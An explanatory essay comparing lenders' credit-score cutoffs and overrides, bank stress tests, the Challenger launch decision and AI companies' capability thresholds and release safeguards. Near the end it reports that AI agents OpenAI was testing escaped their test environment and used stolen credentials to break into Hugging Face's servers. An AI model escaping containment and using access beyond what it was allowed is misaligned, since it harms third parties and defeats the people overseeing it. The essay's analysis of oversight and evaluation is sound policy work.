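A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their debts. The best-known US scores come from the company FICO and run from 300 to 850, with higher scores for safer borrowers. A lender's cutoff is the score below which it normally refuses credit.

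### Setting a cutoff from repayment data

Suppose a lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $9,500 on each default. One default cancels the profit on 19 repaid loans, so the lender breaks even when 5% of borrowers default. The same formula gives the cutoff for adding safeguards.

To find the score that matches a 5% default rate, the lender uses an odds chart, which gives the share of past borrowers at each score who defaulted. Say the rate was 4% for scores from 660 to 679, and 6% for scores from 640 to 659. A thousand loans to the first group earn $100,000 and a thousand to the second lose $100,000, so the cutoff belongs at 660. A lender that looks only at the average default rate can set its cutoff too low. If another thousand borrowers score 680 or more and default at 2%, the lender could approve all three groups and think its cutoff was fine because the average rate, 4%, is below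 5%. Dropping the lowest group would raise its profit from $300,000 to $400,000.

A lender can find out if its chart is wrong. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter dated March 2007 for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor, gives an example in which a credit bureau's chart predicts that one borrower in 20 at a certain score will default, and the bank finds that five in 20 do. With the profit and loss above, that error turns a loan that breaks even into one that loses $2,000 on average. Lenders can detect smaller errors too. If a lender makes 1,000 loans at a predicted default rate of 5%, chance alone will rarely produce more than about 65 defaults, so 70 would suggest that the prediction is too low. The lender can then rebuild the model or, often more easily, move the cutoff.

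Lenders still find out late when a model predicts poorly, because they build their models from old data. The FDIC warns that a model based on good years may predict poorly in a recession. A lender may also lower its cutoff on purpose, accepting higher losses to grow faster. People can then count the losses to tell whether the lender retreated from its standards.

### Overrides in both directions

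In a low-side override, a lender approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, perhaps because they have large savings that the score doesn't count. In a high-side override, the lender refuses an applicant who scored above the cutoff, for example because they have just lost a job.

Lenders usually record the direction of each override and a code for the reason, and then track the loans. For example, a lender might approve 400 low-side overrides for people whose scores predict an 8% default rate, half because they were long-standing customers and half because a branch manager asked. Two years later, 6 of the 200 long-standing customers (3%) and 22 of the 200 people approved at a manager's request (11%) have defaulted. The lender should probably add the length of the customer relationship to its scoring model and stop taking requests from branch managers. Without the codes, it would see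 28 defaults in 400 loans (7%) and know only that its overrides lose money on average.

The FDIC expects banks with a working scoring system to use "considerable caution" when overriding it. Its examiners review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read reports on them and track how the loans perform, and determine whether they have made the bank's loans riskier. Its manual calls a high volume of overrides "equivalent to having no cut-off score", though it accepts a temporary rise while a bank gets used to a new system. Overrides can also favor some groups of applicants over others. In an undated answer, the trade site BankersOnline repeated "word on the street" that examiners look for discrimination when a lender overrides more than 10% of scores, but said the written procedures contain no such figure.

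On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank supervisors replaced the 2011 general guidance on models with looser guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes comparing predictions with real outcomes as sound practice, but it doesn't discuss overrides of credit scores. The guidance is unenforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. It doesn't cover generative AI.

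The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) does not list the FDIC's card manual among the withdrawn documents, and the FDIC directs examiners to the manual as their "primary reference" for credit card banks. So the expectations about overrides described above apparently survive, but in a manual that is nearly 20 years old and covers only card lending.

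### What happened at 620

Economists have closely studied one cutoff, a FICO score of 620 in the US mortgage market. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) uses it to examine whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they can pass on the risk. In securitization, lenders sell their loans to firms that bundle them into securities, and the investors who buy the securities bear the losses from default. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and loan terms, but not what a loan officer might learn about how steady the borrower's income was.

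Keys and colleagues studied more than a million subprime home loans (loans to riskier borrowers) from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold. They compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Among loans made with little or no proof of income, about twice as many were just above 620 as just below. Interest rates and down payments barely differed between the two groups. The loans just above 620 were 10% to 25% more likely to default within two years, even though the higher scores should have made them slightly safer. About 5% of such loans defaulted on average, so the gap was roughly half to one percentage point.

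Keys and colleagues attribute the extra defaults to weaker screening. Investors treated 620 as a rule of thumb, so lenders could sell a loan more easily at 621 than at 619 and had less reason to investigate the borrower with the higher score. Lenders also sold twice as many loans with full proof of income just above a similar line at 600, but defaults on those loans did not differ significantly. That fits the explanation, perhaps because a loan officer had little left to find out. The gap in defaults at 620 also shrank while strict lending laws in Georgia and New Jersey made loans harder to sell, and it returned after legislators relaxed the laws.

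*Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) instead traces the line at 620 to instructions from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give borrowers who scored above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a "particularly detailed" one. Fannie Mae gave similar instructions, and both companies built the cutoffs into software that much of the industry used. Neither refused to buy loans below 620. Lenders therefore had a reason to review applicants below 620 more closely, regardless of how easily they could sell a particular loan.

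Bubb and Kaufman use a simple model to show why such a line can be sensible. In the earlier example, suppose a detailed review costs $95 and catches half of the people who would default. It saves $4,750 on average for each would-be defaulter who applies, so it pays for itself once more than 2% of applicants would default. For applicants just above that risk, the review lowers the default rate among approved loans to about 1%, while the lender skips the review for those just below it, and 2% of them default. The borrowers with slightly better scores therefore default about twice as often, even if the lender never sells a loan. The review also makes it worth considering applicants with a default risk of up to about 7.7%, so the lender now has two cutoffs, as in Pauker and Kassirer's analysis of medical tests.

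Bubb and Kaufman's data included loans that lenders had kept, which the main data in the earlier study did not. In a 2011 version of their paper, they examined loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. The default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of 23.2%, while the share of loans that lenders sold fell by 0.6 points. If easier sales had caused the extra defaults, that share should have risen. They also argue that the laws in Georgia and New Jersey aimed to reduce defaults directly, so a smaller gap there doesn't show that sales were the cause.

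Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) defended the original explanation using data on both sold and kept loans in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*. They found that securitization affected screening for subprime loans with little proof of income, through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman object to singling out these loans, because how much proof a lender demands is part of its screening.

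Bubb and Kaufman seem to explain better where the 620 cutoff came from, and their results show that defaults can jump at a cutoff without a matching jump in loan sales. The ease of selling loans may still have made some subprime lenders careless. But both sides agree that lenders checked people just below 620 more carefully than people just above it, and that this affected who defaulted.

A capability threshold could have the same effect. OpenAI's staff have to prepare a Safeguards Report only for a model that reaches a threshold, so a model just below it could be more dangerous in use than a slightly more capable one.

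### The end of the minimum

Fannie Mae later made 620 an actual minimum for loans that went through its software, Desktop Underwriter. According to Bubb and Kaufman, no score had made a loan ineligible before 2008. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* reports that the company dropped the minimum for files created on or after November 16, 2025.

Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the minimum credit score had only determined who could get a full assessment. Desktop Underwriter then assessed the risk with its own model, which uses details of a borrower's credit history and other factors such as debts and reserves. Fannie Mae now uses that model to set its minimum standard, and it expected the change to have a "negligible" effect on the number of approvals. Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum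 credit score for DU loans* reports that Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting" but a big one for consumers.

If Fannie Mae's forecast is right, the minimum score had little effect on approvals because a better test had made it redundant. But its overall effect may have been larger if it discouraged people with scores below 620 from applying.

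A cutoff also has to change when the score behind it does. Fannie Mae began to allow a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, in April 2026 (Fannie Mae, 2026), and the regulator opened it to all lenders in September (Once, 2026). When the first VantageScore appeared, the FDIC warned that people might get higher numbers on its scale without being safer borrowers. A lender can use repayment data to find the equivalent of its old cutoff, but an AI company that replaces an outdated test has to choose the new passing score without such data.

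### The loans that nobody made

Even repayment data are incomplete, because they don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender's records therefore show the losses from a cutoff that is too low, but not whether a cutoff that is too high is turning away good customers.

Lenders fill this gap with reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have performed. The FDIC says that the data for building a scoring model normally include about 750 refused applicants, along with at least 1,000 good accounts and 1,000 bad ones. The simplest approach assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same score, but loan officers approve low scorers because they see something favorable in them. In the override example, long-standing customers defaulted at 3% instead of the predicted 8%. A lender that lowered its cutoff because of their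 record would lose money on the other low scorers.

Lenders can also look up how refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. The most reliable method would be to approve a random sample of people below the cutoff, but the FDIC considers it too expensive to make loans just to improve a model. In the example, 1,000 such loans would lose $100,000 at a 6% default rate, but a large lender might still find that a fair price for learning whether its cutoff is right.

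The same problem arises when an AI company releases a model only with safeguards. If nobody uses the model to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the model may not have been dangerous, or nobody may have tried. The company can test the model in-house without safeguards and study the requests its filters block. It can also watch what people do with comparable models that other developers release with weaker protections, much as a lender looks up the applicants it refused. But it can't responsibly switch off the safeguards for a random sample of users, because one successful attack could kill thousands of people. A year without an attack is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards are unnecessary.

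### Who gets a reason, and who pays

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The lender has to name the factors behind a low score, such as a short credit history, not just the score itself. If the applicant passed the score but a loan officer refused the loan, which is called a high-side override, the reasons must come from the officer's review. An applicant who knows the reasons can correct an error in the credit report or try another lender.

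This duty protects people from a cost that the lender's calculation leaves out. In the example, a lender that wrongly approves a loan loses $9,500, unless it has sold the loan, and the borrower may lose a home. If it wrongly refuses one, it gives up only $500, but the applicant goes without the loan. If each borrower who repays would gain $1,000 from the loan, the break-even default rate for lender and borrower together would be 1,500/11,000, or about 13.6%, before counting the harm to borrowers who default. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mortgage Lending Standards Are Too Tight* (2026) says that homeownership has gradually moved out of reach for many Americans, especially young adults, racial minorities, rural residents and people with low or moderate incomes.

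In AI, a wrong approval is the error that mostly hurts outsiders, and nobody has to give them the reasons for it.

### What a lender has that an AI company lacks

A leading AI company makes only a few major release decisions a year and has no default rate to set a threshold by. It could still copy the way lenders record overrides. The company would have too few cases to calculate which reasons for an override tend to be good ones, but staff could record each override, note whether it was stricter or more lenient than the threshold, and review it a year later.

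Lenders, like AI companies, choose their own cutoffs and profit from approvals. But a lender that keeps its loans loses money if its cutoff is careless, usually within a few years. An AI company is more like a lender that sells its loans, because others would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

Mortgage lenders that sold their loans faced some discipline, because large buyers had money at stake. Bubb and Kaufman conclude that two of these buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, could partly control how carefully lenders checked borrowers. The two companies wrote the review rules into contracts and software, and could stop doing business with a lender that broke the rules. The people who would bear the losses from a dangerous AI model have no comparable contract with the company that releases it.

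## What do bank stress tests show?

Taxpayers may have to rescue a large bank that fails, so governments don't let banks decide alone how much loss they should be able to survive. A stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. It resembles a capability evaluation more closely than a credit score does, because regulators have to act on the result before the disaster it describes, and that disaster rarely happens.

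### How a stress test works

A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with plenty of capital can take large losses and still repay its depositors. Regulators divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the US weights as 0% for government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans.

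The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, starts with a hypothetical recession. In the Fed's 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Staff feed the scenario and each bank's data into 21 models, which project the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the models assume a bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so a bank can't pass by cutting its lending in the recession. Staff then compare each bank's lowest projected capital ratio with a minimum of 4.5%.

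A hypothetical bank has $1,000 billion in risk-weighted assets and $100 billion in capital, a ratio of 10%. In the scenario, it loses $60 billion on loans and trades but earns $25 billion from its ordinary business. Ignoring taxes, its capital falls to $65 billion and its ratio to 6.5%, so it passes.

Since 2020 the result has also determined how much capital the bank must hold in advance. Its "stress capital buffer" is the projected fall in the ratio, here 3.5 percentage points, plus a year of planned dividends. If the bank plans to pay $5 billion, or 0.5 points, its buffer is 4%, and it must hold 8.5%. If it then paid the dividends and took the projected losses, it would still have 4.5%. The largest banks also face a surcharge. A bank that drops below its requirement can stay open, but the rules automatically limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

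The buffer can't be smaller than 2.5%. If the example bank's ratio fell by only 1.6 points, the formula would give 2.1% and the rule would raise that to 2.5%. A slightly better or worse result would then leave the buffer unchanged.

### The test of 2009

The first US test of this kind, in 2009, is the strongest evidence that stress tests are useful. By late 2008, investors couldn't tell which large banks had enough capital to survive their mortgage losses. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the US Treasury during the test. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he recalls that many banks could not credibly answer questions about their losses, so investors assumed the worst. Bank shares fell, which made it harder for the banks to raise the capital they needed.

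Supervisors tested the 19 largest US bank holding companies and published the results for each in May 2009. Ten were short of capital, by $75 billion in total, and had six months to raise it. Nine raised the money from private investors by the deadline. By November, common equity at the ten had risen by more than $77 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2009). Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

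The test clearly informed decisions, because each of the ten banks that failed had to raise a specific amount of capital that it would not have had to raise if it had passed. The failures probably also made the passing results more believable.

It is harder to show that publication calmed the markets. The government was also guaranteeing bank funding, the Fed was supporting the financial system, and the economy began to recover in July. Taxpayers already had stakes worth just under $190 billion in 18 of the 19 companies, and the Treasury could supply capital if a bank couldn't raise enough privately. Barr took part in the rescue and may be inclined to credit it, but he acknowledges that the public money behind the test played a big role in the test's success.

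That backstop also made it easier to report a shortfall. Without it, announcing that ten of the largest banks were short of capital might have started a panic, and supervisors would have been under great pressure to find the banks fine. Karnofsky described a similar pressure, which Anthropic reduced by weakening the consequence of crossing a threshold. In 2009, the banks still had to raise the capital even though the backstop had reduced the pressure on supervisors.

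### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier US stress test failed badly. In 1992 Congress told a new agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to test whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive ten years of severe conditions. OFHEO spent almost a decade building the test, which took effect in 2002. That year the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that the two companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they could meet the standard.

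Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the older data, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely. The model predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years, but the actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

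The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% in the test and by almost 18% in reality. Frame and colleagues criticize OFHEO for assuming that prices would rise slightly for the first ten quarters, since mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. They don't blame it for failing to foresee the size of the crash, which surprised most people.

Finally, the test covered only mortgages that the companies already held or guaranteed. A test at the start of 2006 therefore left out more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008, because they were made in 2006 and 2007. A capability evaluation has a similar gap if it covers a model as released but not the tools that people later build for it.

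Frame and colleagues calculated what a better test would have shown. With the old model, projected losses exceeded the legal minimum for capital only in the third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed. Updating the model with newer data would have given that warning at the end of 2007. Adding variables such as credit scores and using the actual fall in house prices would have given it almost two years before the rescue, but nobody could have known in advance how prices would fall.

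The passing results therefore hid a warning that OFHEO could have had about nine months early. It is less clear that they delayed action. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year, and its initial 2005 budget authorization withheld the money until its director, who was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, was replaced. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Even a determined regulator would have had to make the companies shrink, charge more or raise capital in a falling market, which could have made the crisis worse.

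The test also barely affected how much capital the companies held. For most of the time it was in use, it reassured people about a level of capital that a separate minimum in the 1992 law had set. From 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's minimum was between 3% and 4.5%, while the test never required as much as 2%.

### Dexia

The French-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test on July 15, 2011, and took a government bailout 86 days later. The European Banking Authority (EBA) ran the test with national and European institutions. It covered 90 banks that held more than 65% of the EU's banking assets, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011).

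Dexia passed the stress test comfortably. FIRSTonline reports that its capital ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4% in the harsh scenario, against a pass mark of 5%, and that only eight banks did better. Dexia announced in a press release that it did not need to raise more capital.

The test's scenario left out the danger that worried investors most, a government default, even though several European governments were struggling with their debts. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reports that after Dexia's troubles, the EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, admitted the test had failed to reassure markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures". A capital test also can't show whether other lenders will keep funding a bank, and a bank can run out of cash while its capital ratio looks healthy.

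*Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (Agence Europe, 2011) reports that the European Commission defended the test by arguing that the market for government debt had deteriorated since July. That explains why Dexia's condition changed, but a stress test is supposed to show what would happen if conditions got worse. A column reposted by Value Investing World (2011) called the exercise a charade with rules rigged so that only a few unimportant banks would fail. Nothing in the record proves that intent, but the 2009 US test had included a further fall in house prices, the outcome investors feared then. More than half of the banks in that test fell short, compared with eight of the 90 in the European one.

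Dexia's pass probably did not delay the formal response by much. The European Banking Authority (2011) recommended that banks below 5% present a plan by October 15 to restore their capital. Dexia's bailout came around October 9, before such a plan would have been due. A public fail might have led Dexia to act sooner or investors to flee sooner.

### Should banks see the models?

US banks have long complained that they can't predict their own capital requirements. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed to make it publish its models and scenarios for comment. The Fed had already announced that month that it would propose doing this, and it gave several reasons in its 2025 proposal. If banks know how a new line of business will affect their requirement, they can plan their capital and lend more confidently. Academics and analysts can find errors in the models. The public can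 check that the Fed treats banks fairly, and investors can judge a bank's risks better.

Barr objects that full disclosure would be like handing out the exam questions in advance. Suppose the Fed's model projects that a recession would cause losses of 4% on one type of loan and 5% on another, but the true figure for the first type is 7%. A bank that moves $100 billion from the second type to the first lowers its projected losses by $1 billion but raises its true losses by $2 billion. If every bank studies the same model, many may make the same move, and a single shock could hurt them at once.

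Banks have gamed the test before. In the late 2010s, some bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But as a real recession began, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The episode supports Barr's worry about gaming, but keeping part of the models secret did not prevent it.

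He expects the comment process to weaken the test, because banks will object when a model overstates their losses and stay quiet when it understates them. He also thinks models will go out of date if the Fed has to seek comment on every significant change. The Fannie Mae case supports this. OFHEO had to publish its test in enough detail for anyone to run it, and Frame and colleagues think this made the model cumbersome to change. But they also blame the companies' political power, and the Fed is a much stronger regulator than OFHEO was. The Fed's disclosure plan also includes a yearly cycle for reviewing the models.

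### The rules after 2026

The Fed's board approved the changes on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one, with Barr against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now invite comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects this to make requirements about 50% less volatile without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn).

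That figure is about what one would expect if results vary randomly around a stable level. If a bank's projected falls in three successive tests are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the two-test average moves from (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 to (*x*₂ + *x*₃)/2, a change of (*x*₃ − *x*₁)/2, or half the difference between the first and third results. But if risk is rising steadily, averaging makes the requirement lag behind it. With projected falls of 3, 4 and 5 points, the latest average is 4.5, half a point below the latest result.

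The Levy Economics Institute's paper raises this objection and argues that the test already misses an important risk. The projected fall in the banks' combined capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, largely because high interest rates increased their projected income. High rates also reduce the value of a bank's older fixed-rate assets, and the capital ratio only partly reflects those losses. The scenario assumes that rates fall as unemployment rises, so it excludes a recession in which rates stay high. A similar omission made Dexia look safe, but that doesn't mean US banks are in the same danger.

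Supervisors now have less room for judgment in the test. Until 2020, the Fed could stop a bank's payouts to shareholders for poor capital planning, even if the bank's numbers were good. Banks called this "qualitative objection" subjective, and the Fed dropped it when it introduced the buffer. Examiners still assess capital planning, but as part of ordinary supervision. Barr thinks the Fed lost some ability to respond to a bank's particular circumstances. Anthropic, by contrast, made more room for judgment in 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a case that staff have to argue.

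The 2026 test lacked its main consequence because it could not change any bank's capital requirement. In February, the Fed had voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the frozen buffers outdated and a sign of the stagnation he had predicted. However, a one-year freeze while the rules are changing is weak evidence of lasting stagnation.

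In June all 32 banks passed the stress test. Together they could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% in the test scenario, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). 鲍 reports that large banks then paid out a record amount to shareholders. Because the Fed had already fixed their buffers, passing did not allow them to pay out more. Supervisors and investors still learned something about the banks from the results, but anyone who cited them as the reason the payouts were allowed would have been using the test to shield themselves from criticism.

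Barr would permanently separate stress tests from capital requirements. Regulations would set most capital requirements, at a higher level to make up for the lost buffers, and supervisors would use stress tests to look for weaknesses. Banks would have less reason to dispute the models, and the Fed could change them quickly and try several scenarios. Barr accepts that requirements would fit individual banks less closely. His plan would keep capital high whatever the tests found. An AI company that cut the link between its tests and its safeguards would also be freer to change its tests, but it would lose protection unless it first required strong safeguards for every model.

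### Four differences from AI thresholds

| | US bank stress test | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs it? | The Fed, after public comment | The company |
| Who runs it? | The Fed, using data from the banks | Mainly the company, with some outside testing |
| Is the consequence automatic? | Normally, through the buffer formula | No, because company leaders judge the evidence and the safeguards |
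| Who may appeal? | A bank can ask the Fed to reconsider its buffer | Outsiders have no formal right to contest a decision |

A bank has to game a test that someone else wrote, while an AI company can choose an easier test, interpret an unclear result or revise the threshold without breaking its own rules. AI companies also use different tests from one another, so nobody can compare the results of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the way investors could compare those of the 19 banks tested in 2009.

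AI is becoming more like banking in that outsiders do some of the testing. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's private evidence, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some leading models. But METR depends on the access companies agree to give, whereas the Fed collects detailed data from every bank it tests and publishes results for each one. No outside evaluator sets the thresholds for the three AI companies, and none can automatically tie a model's safeguards to a score.

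The fight over disclosure suggests that companies could publish the passing score and its consequences, while an outside body keeps the questions secret and replaces them often. Secret questions are harder to game and can't leak into a model's training data, and in biology they may be dangerous to publish. But the outside body would have to work much faster than the Fed. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a test that changed once a year could be out of date for most of the models it covered.

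Adopting the banks' right of appeal for AI thresholds would mostly help AI companies. A bank can contest a capital requirement it considers too high, but the taxpayers who might have to rescue it can't ask the Fed to reconsider a pass. Taxpayers can comment on the scenarios and models, which is more than the public can do before an AI company applies its thresholds.

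## Who bears the burden of departing from a threshold?

When an AI company releases a model despite a worrying or unclear result, three burdens can fall on different people. Before the decision, whoever carries the burden of proof has to supply the evidence and loses the argument if it is inconclusive. Afterwards, someone may have to answer for the decision to a board, a regulator or a court. If the decision was wrong, people who had no say in it may suffer the harm.

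The burden of proof can determine a decision even when everyone agrees about the evidence. Suppose staff put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%. The company adds safeguards if those who want to omit them must show that the chance is below 5%, but omits them if those who want them must show that it is above 50%. In the earlier example, where needless safeguards cost $10 million and needed ones save a net $190 million, omitting them at 20% loses an average of $38 million, while adding them wastes an average of $8 million.

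### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to postpone the next morning's launch. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged this advice in a conference call. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

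Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor Thiokol, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, that this time it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not safe. Thiokol's vice president of engineering gave a similar account. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation against launching, at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the engineers' objections.

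The sociologist Diane Vaughan read the same events differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's managers broke no rules that night. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had seen hot gas damage the seals, studied the damage and accepted it as tolerable, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Managers routinely challenged contractors' data, and Thiokol's case had weaknesses, since the 53°F limit was new and seals had also been damaged on a flight in warm weather. On this reading, earlier decisions had made flying with imperfect seals the accepted position, so the engineers who wanted to change it had to supply the evidence, even if nobody meant to reverse the burden of proof.

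If the Commission was right, a company can do a lot of good by writing down who carries the burden of proof and protecting staff from pressure. Vaughan's account is more worrying, because people who follow every written rule can still come to accept more and more risk. To prevent this, they would have to regularly reconsider whether they would still accept risks they accepted years ago.

The engineers might have met even the harder burden with data they already had. The Commission counted seal damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 300 times (35/10,626). Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. But the discussion that night concentrated on flights with damage, and the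 pattern was hard to see without the undamaged flights, nearly all of which were warm.

### Where doubt leads to safeguards, and where it leads to release

AI companies place the burden of proof differently from one question to the next.

| If this is unclear | What happens | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an OpenAI model has reached High | OpenAI has treated several such models as High | Staff who think it is below |
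| Whether an Anthropic model has crossed the basic weapons threshold | Anthropic keeps its protections | Staff who want to remove them |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a Google DeepMind model past a critical level | The company requires a safety case | Staff who want the release |
| Whether Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors | Its promise to delay does not apply | Anyone who wants the delay |
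| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods | OpenAI treated it as unable to | Anyone who thinks it could |

The last row comes from the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in which OpenAI resolved two uncertainties in opposite ways. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but applied that label as a precaution. It also had no definitive way to measure whether the model could operate alone for long periods, but concluded from substitute tests and its experts' judgment that extra safeguards weren't necessary.

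OpenAI's framework for regulators requires staff to document why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This could make later objections easier, because someone who wants to restrict the model can show that one of those conditions has occurred without arguing the whole case again. The rule would be more useful if system cards listed the conditions.

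Even where those who want a release formally have to show that it is safe, someone else usually has to act to stop it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises but has no veto, so if leadership favors a release, only the board can reverse the decision. Thiokol in effect had a veto over the Challenger launch in 1986, because a senior NASA manager said during the call beforehand that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, but it gave up that veto under pressure.

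### Staff who object

OpenAI lets employees report suspected breaches of its framework through an internal policy on raising concerns. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation. It also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on it.

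Under SB 53, once an employee shows in court that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Without that shift, the employee would have to prove the employer's motive, even though the employer holds most of the documents.

A dispute at OpenAI shows where this protection may end. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety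 team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said it fired the researchers for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI gave no further details. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

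Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and outside evaluations would become harder to arrange if staff ignored the agreed limits. It would help to know what the policy said before the investigation, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone for sharing similar details that made the company look good.

The firings may discourage other employees whichever account is true, because colleagues don't know which one is either. The researchers wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissal had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who wants to give METR unwelcome information now has to guess what is allowed, and could be fired for guessing wrong. METR isn't among the recipients SB 53 lists, so the law might not protect that employee. Later in October, twenty House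 Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

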